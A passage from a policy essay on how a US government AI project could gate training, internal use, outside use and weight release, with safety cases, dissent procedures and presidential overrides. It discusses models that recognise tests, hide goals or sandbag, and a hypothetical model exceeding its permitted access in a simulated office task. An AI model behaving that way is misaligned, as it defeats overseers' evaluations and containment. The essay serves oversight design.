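The split had limits. Many of the new regulators came from the AEC, and the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the old promotional attitude still influenced them. The split also didn't cover most of what the government built for itself, and federal weapons plants did not get even an advisory safety board until 1988. A federal AI model would be more like a weapons plant than a commercial power station, so a law separating AI promotion from AI licensing would protect against a bad government release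 only if it explicitly covered the government's own models.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) warns that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The government started the atomic bomb project and understood the science behind it, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* notes, whereas companies have most of the expertise in frontier AI. Officials running a state project would probably depend on contractors who knew more than they did, as NASA depended on Thiokol. The contract should therefore ensure that the company doesn't lose the work if it refuses to certify a model.

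### A model has no single launch

An AI model can do harm before any public release, unlike a rocket, which stays on the ground until launch. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a spy could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could speed up AI research until people can no longer follow it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test. If a government kept its model secret, there might never be a public launch to stop.

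Publishing the weights is the hardest step to undo. A project can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot retrieve downloaded weights, and people who have them can train out the safeguards. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, has said that open models can serve good or "nefarious" purposes once released, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

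Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before and after the main training run, before internal use, and whenever the model gets access to new systems or data. She includes none for public use or for publishing weights. Forethought's treaty covers both, but does not make the start of internal use a separate decision. A state project would need gates at all these stages.

### Tests that a model may recognise

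Hastings-Woodhouse would require the project's teams to present a safety case at each checkpoint. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Nuclear regulators require one from a reactor's designer, who must show that a large-scale core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that figure from long experience with pumps, valves and pipes. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier models, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous they are.

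If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 such tasks, the rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at a million tasks a day.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell the two apart. Such a model might hide its goals during a test, or deliberately do badly to conceal an ability (sandbagging). Suppose it recognised nine in ten of the 3,000 tasks as tests and behaved well on them because it did. Only the other 300 would measure its ordinary behaviour, and the possible failure rate would rise to 1%, or 10,000 failures a day. The testers could not make this correction because they would not know how many tasks the model had recognised.

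Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that a project that required one would probably have to pause. That follows from her premises, but a standard that no model can meet will produce a steady demand for waivers. Narrower claims would be easier to enforce. A project that cannot show that a model is safe in general might still be able to show that the model cannot reach the internet from a sealed building. The board could then approve the model for use only inside that building.

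### Secrecy and the shortage of reviewers

Publicity did much to protect technical standards from political pressure in earlier cases. The two-month vaccine standard was hard to change partly because newspapers had already printed it. A state AI project would keep many of its criteria and results secret, sometimes for good reason, since a detailed test for bioweapons skills could help someone build a weapon.

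A secret project can still prevent officials from changing its release criteria unnoticed. Before training begins, it could deposit a sealed copy of the criteria with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Cleared staff could later compare that copy with the criteria reviewers used. The project could also publish facts that reveal nothing about the model, such as the date of each review, the number of dissents and whether anyone granted a waiver.

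Qualified reviewers will be scarce. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a national project might recruit many or even most of the leading laboratories' employees. She also cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so a good publication record would not be enough. Rival companies would be gone too, and Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice.

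The government should therefore hire the reviewers before the project starts recruiting, and pay them as much as the project pays its staff. It could also give security clearances to testers from allied countries, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute. A president could cut off their access but could not dismiss them.

### A foreign rival

A rival's progress makes waiting riskier. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders with ambiguous safety results asking whether to "delay the next training run by 3 months" just as they learn that China has stolen the model's weights, a question that might have no good answer.

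China's progress would not make the American model safer. The engineers who estimate the danger should not see the intelligence about China, and the official who accepts the risk should see both the engineers' estimate and the intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes something close to this, with one team that only measures risk and a separate division that follows foreign programmes. The intelligence estimate also needs a date and a named author, so that investigators can later check whether China was as close as officials claimed.

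A national project could have more time to be careful, because pooling the country's computers might lengthen its lead. Forethought doubts that it would use the time. If politicians had justified the project by the need to beat China, they might find it harder to slow down when doing so mattered most.

### Four points of decision

A gate for such a project could borrow from all the fields covered so far. It would need four main points of decision.

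| Gate | What the project must show | Can it reverse a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | It can secure and contain the model it expects to build | Usually, by stopping the run |
| Internal use | The model keeps to its permitted tasks, and staff can shut it down | Partly, but not a theft or an escape |
| Outside use | Safeguards hold against determined users | Partly, by cutting off access |
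| Weight release | The model is acceptably safe after users remove its safeguards | No |

Approval at each gate should cover a particular version of the model, with a stated set of tools and users. Connecting the model to the power grid later would require a new approval. A law should also define "outside use" by who can access the model, so that officials could not classify a release to a million people as a trial.

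### The criteria and the technical authority

The project should settle the criteria for all four gates before the large training run and, ideally, before anyone promises a date. Each criterion should name the test, the version and tools it applies to, the number of attempts and the passing score. It should also state that the model waits if the result is unclear. Hastings-Woodhouse would set a lower threshold for reporting a dangerous ability than for stopping work, so that leaders hear of a problem while they still have time to act.

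A technical authority outside the project would control these criteria. It alone could grant waivers, and it would decide whether a strange result counted as an anomaly. NASA's engineers did not get that second power after the Columbia accident. Congress would fund the authority through a separate budget line.

The authority would also need its own computers. If it had to borrow the project's, its tests would compete for computer time with work promised by a set date, and managers could shorten a review by delaying the authority's access. It should also keep some tests that the project has never seen, because engineers who know the questions may train the model to answer them.

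### Review, dissent and emergency stops

Before each review meeting, the project and the authority should submit written positions, and the board should hear from the authority separately. Anyone on the project, including a contractor's employee, should be able to file a formal dissent while the analysis is under way. Starliner's engineers lacked that option while managers were choosing what to test.

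Hastings-Woodhouse takes her dissent procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel examines an employee's objection and the employee can appeal. Ideally the panel's members are experts from outside the employee's chain of command. She adds a surrogate who argues the case so that the dissenter can stay anonymous. Congress would have to protect people who use this procedure, because it is unclear whether existing whistleblower law covers them.

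Because some problems cannot wait for a meeting, the same proposal would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through one designated contact. That person would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the run stopped would require a written justification within an hour, then approval from increasingly senior officials. A spy or a disgruntled employee could use this power for sabotage, but limiting the first halt to an hour keeps the damage small, and a false stop of that length does far less harm than a model that escapes.

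### The outside board

The board would have five members with full security clearance and the right to enter any site. It would judge only whether the model was safe enough for the proposed step. Hastings-Woodhouse would leave strategy to elected leaders, though she admits the line between safety and strategy is not always clear.

If each approval needed four votes out of five, any two members could hold a model back. Presidents have weakened other safety boards by leaving seats vacant, but this board could approve nothing with fewer than four members, so a president who wanted a quick release would have a reason to fill vacancies.

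After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the members of a board with this much power. A second group, at the GAO, should therefore have the same access but no power over the project. It would tell the congressional committees how each decision was made and whether the criteria had changed.

### The signed override

Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president stop a training run but would leave the decision to resume with the board. Letting the president overrule the board in both directions is easier to defend in a democracy, and probably in court. To overrule the board, the president would personally sign a document containing the technical authority's unedited findings and the reasons for going ahead. The override would cover one version of the model and one use, and it would expire.

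Congress already requires something similar for covert operations. The president must approve each one in a written finding, which cannot authorise an operation retroactively. The intelligence committees normally learn of the finding before the operation begins. The procedure shows that a president can explain a decision to Congress while keeping the reasons secret from enemies.

For an AI model, the committees could receive notice of an override 72 hours before the model is used outside the government and 30 days before its weights are released. In an attack or similar emergency, the president could use the model inside the government at once and report to the committees within two days. Weight releases should have no such exception, because it is hard to imagine an emergency that requires giving the model to everyone, including the enemy.

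### A release promised for 4 July

Suppose that on 5 May 2028 a president promises to open a government-built model to the public on 4 July, 60 days later. The technical authority receives the final version on the day of the promise and starts a 45-day review, due to end on 19 June. That leaves 15 days before the opening. If the model fails and the repaired version needs another full review, that version must arrive by 20 May to meet the promised date, 30 days before the first review is due to end.

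On day 30, 4 June, the model fails a test of whether it stays within its permitted access while doing office work on a simulated network. The criterion requires 95% confidence that the model oversteps in fewer than 1% of tasks, which takes about 300 tasks without a failure. It oversteps in 6 of the first 200. Project staff already use the same version for their own work, so the authority also reopens the internal-use gate and cuts the model's access to the project's networks that afternoon.

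The engineers deliver a fix on 14 June. They have trained the model further on tasks like the ones it failed, and it now completes the original 200 without overstepping. The project manager asks the authority to accept this as a pass. But 200 clean tasks are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so this result would not meet the criterion even on new tasks. Because the tasks are reused, the model may also have learned only to behave well on this test. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that hasty patches can reinforce bad behaviour instead of removing it. The authority therefore tests the model on tasks it has kept back.

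The fix has also changed the model, so the first 30 days of results describe a version that nobody now wants to release. Some of them may still apply. The project has these choices:

| Choice | Earliest release | Who can force it |
|---|---|---|
| Review the fixed model from the start | 29 July | The technical authority, or any two board members |
| Repeat only the tests the fix could affect, in 20 days | 4 July | Nobody alone; the authority and four board members must agree |
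| Open the original model without access to other systems | 4 July | Nobody alone; the project proposes it and four board members must agree |
| Release a version that has not passed | 4 July | The president, by a signed override |
| Postpone everything | Any later date | The president |

The 20-day review would deserve the most suspicion because it ends exactly on the promised date. The authority should list the tests the fix could affect before anyone estimates how long they will take. Otherwise, it may leave tests off the list to meet that date.

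Opening a limited version is probably the best choice if the rest of the original review finishes cleanly on 19 June. The public could ask the model questions on 4 July, which would give the president something to announce. Meanwhile, the fixed version, which could act on other systems, would go through a full review. As with the zero-power reactors, the harder step would need its own gate and should have no promised date.

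If the president insisted on the full release, the override would have to reach Congress by 1 July. It would state that the original version exceeded its permitted access in 3% of test tasks, or that nobody had finished reviewing the fixed version. If the promise had been to publish the weights, the 30-day notice would have been due on 4 June, the day of the failed test.

The president could have avoided most of this by announcing the date later. A schedule with room for one late failure would need about 100 days: 45 for the review, 10 for the fix and 45 for the second review. If the president announced the date only after the model had passed, the schedule would need no spare days.

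### Objections

Aschenbrenner would object that this procedure is too slow for the period he expects, in which the situation changes every week. He compares managing it to fighting a war. The delays could be serious. If the project was six months ahead of its rival and each of three gates added 20 days, the gates would use up a third of the lead.

The objection is strongest for training runs and internal use, because they keep a country ahead. Reviewers can reduce the delay by working alongside the engineers and reviewing small changes in days. Outside use matters less to the race, because the government would already have the model. For a weight release, the objection is a reason to keep the gate, since publishing the weights would give the rival the model. If models started changing every week, no human review could keep up, and the government would have to choose between limiting what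 they could do and using them without knowing whether they were safe.

A second complaint, that experts should not be able to veto an elected leader, does not apply to this design because the president can overrule them within days, or within a month for weights. But if the president can always override the gate, it may not stop anything. A president who has promised a date on television might sign an override without much hesitation, especially if the president's party controls Congress.

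The president could well sign anyway. But signing still changes the decision, because the president can no longer claim not to have known about the failures, as NASA's top officials could after Challenger. A president who has to read the number of failures and sign below it might choose the limited version instead, and advisers who expect that conversation might settle for a less ambitious promise in the first place.

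The hardest objection to answer is that a gate gives false comfort. If models can tell when they are being tested and nobody can write a complete safety case, official approval may persuade people to trust a system they would otherwise have treated with caution. Forethought adds that a single project's checks would be policies that are easy to reverse, and asks what would stop a project with enormous power from ignoring them.

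Part of this objection has no good answer, because a legal gate cannot stop a government that is determined to ignore the law. The risk of misplaced trust is easier to reduce. Each approval could list what the reviewers did not test and expire after six months unless the project produced new evidence. When the tests are too weak to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the board can limit how many people use the model and what it may do for them, so that a mistake does less damage. Without a gate, officials would decide on the same weak evidence without having to record its limits.
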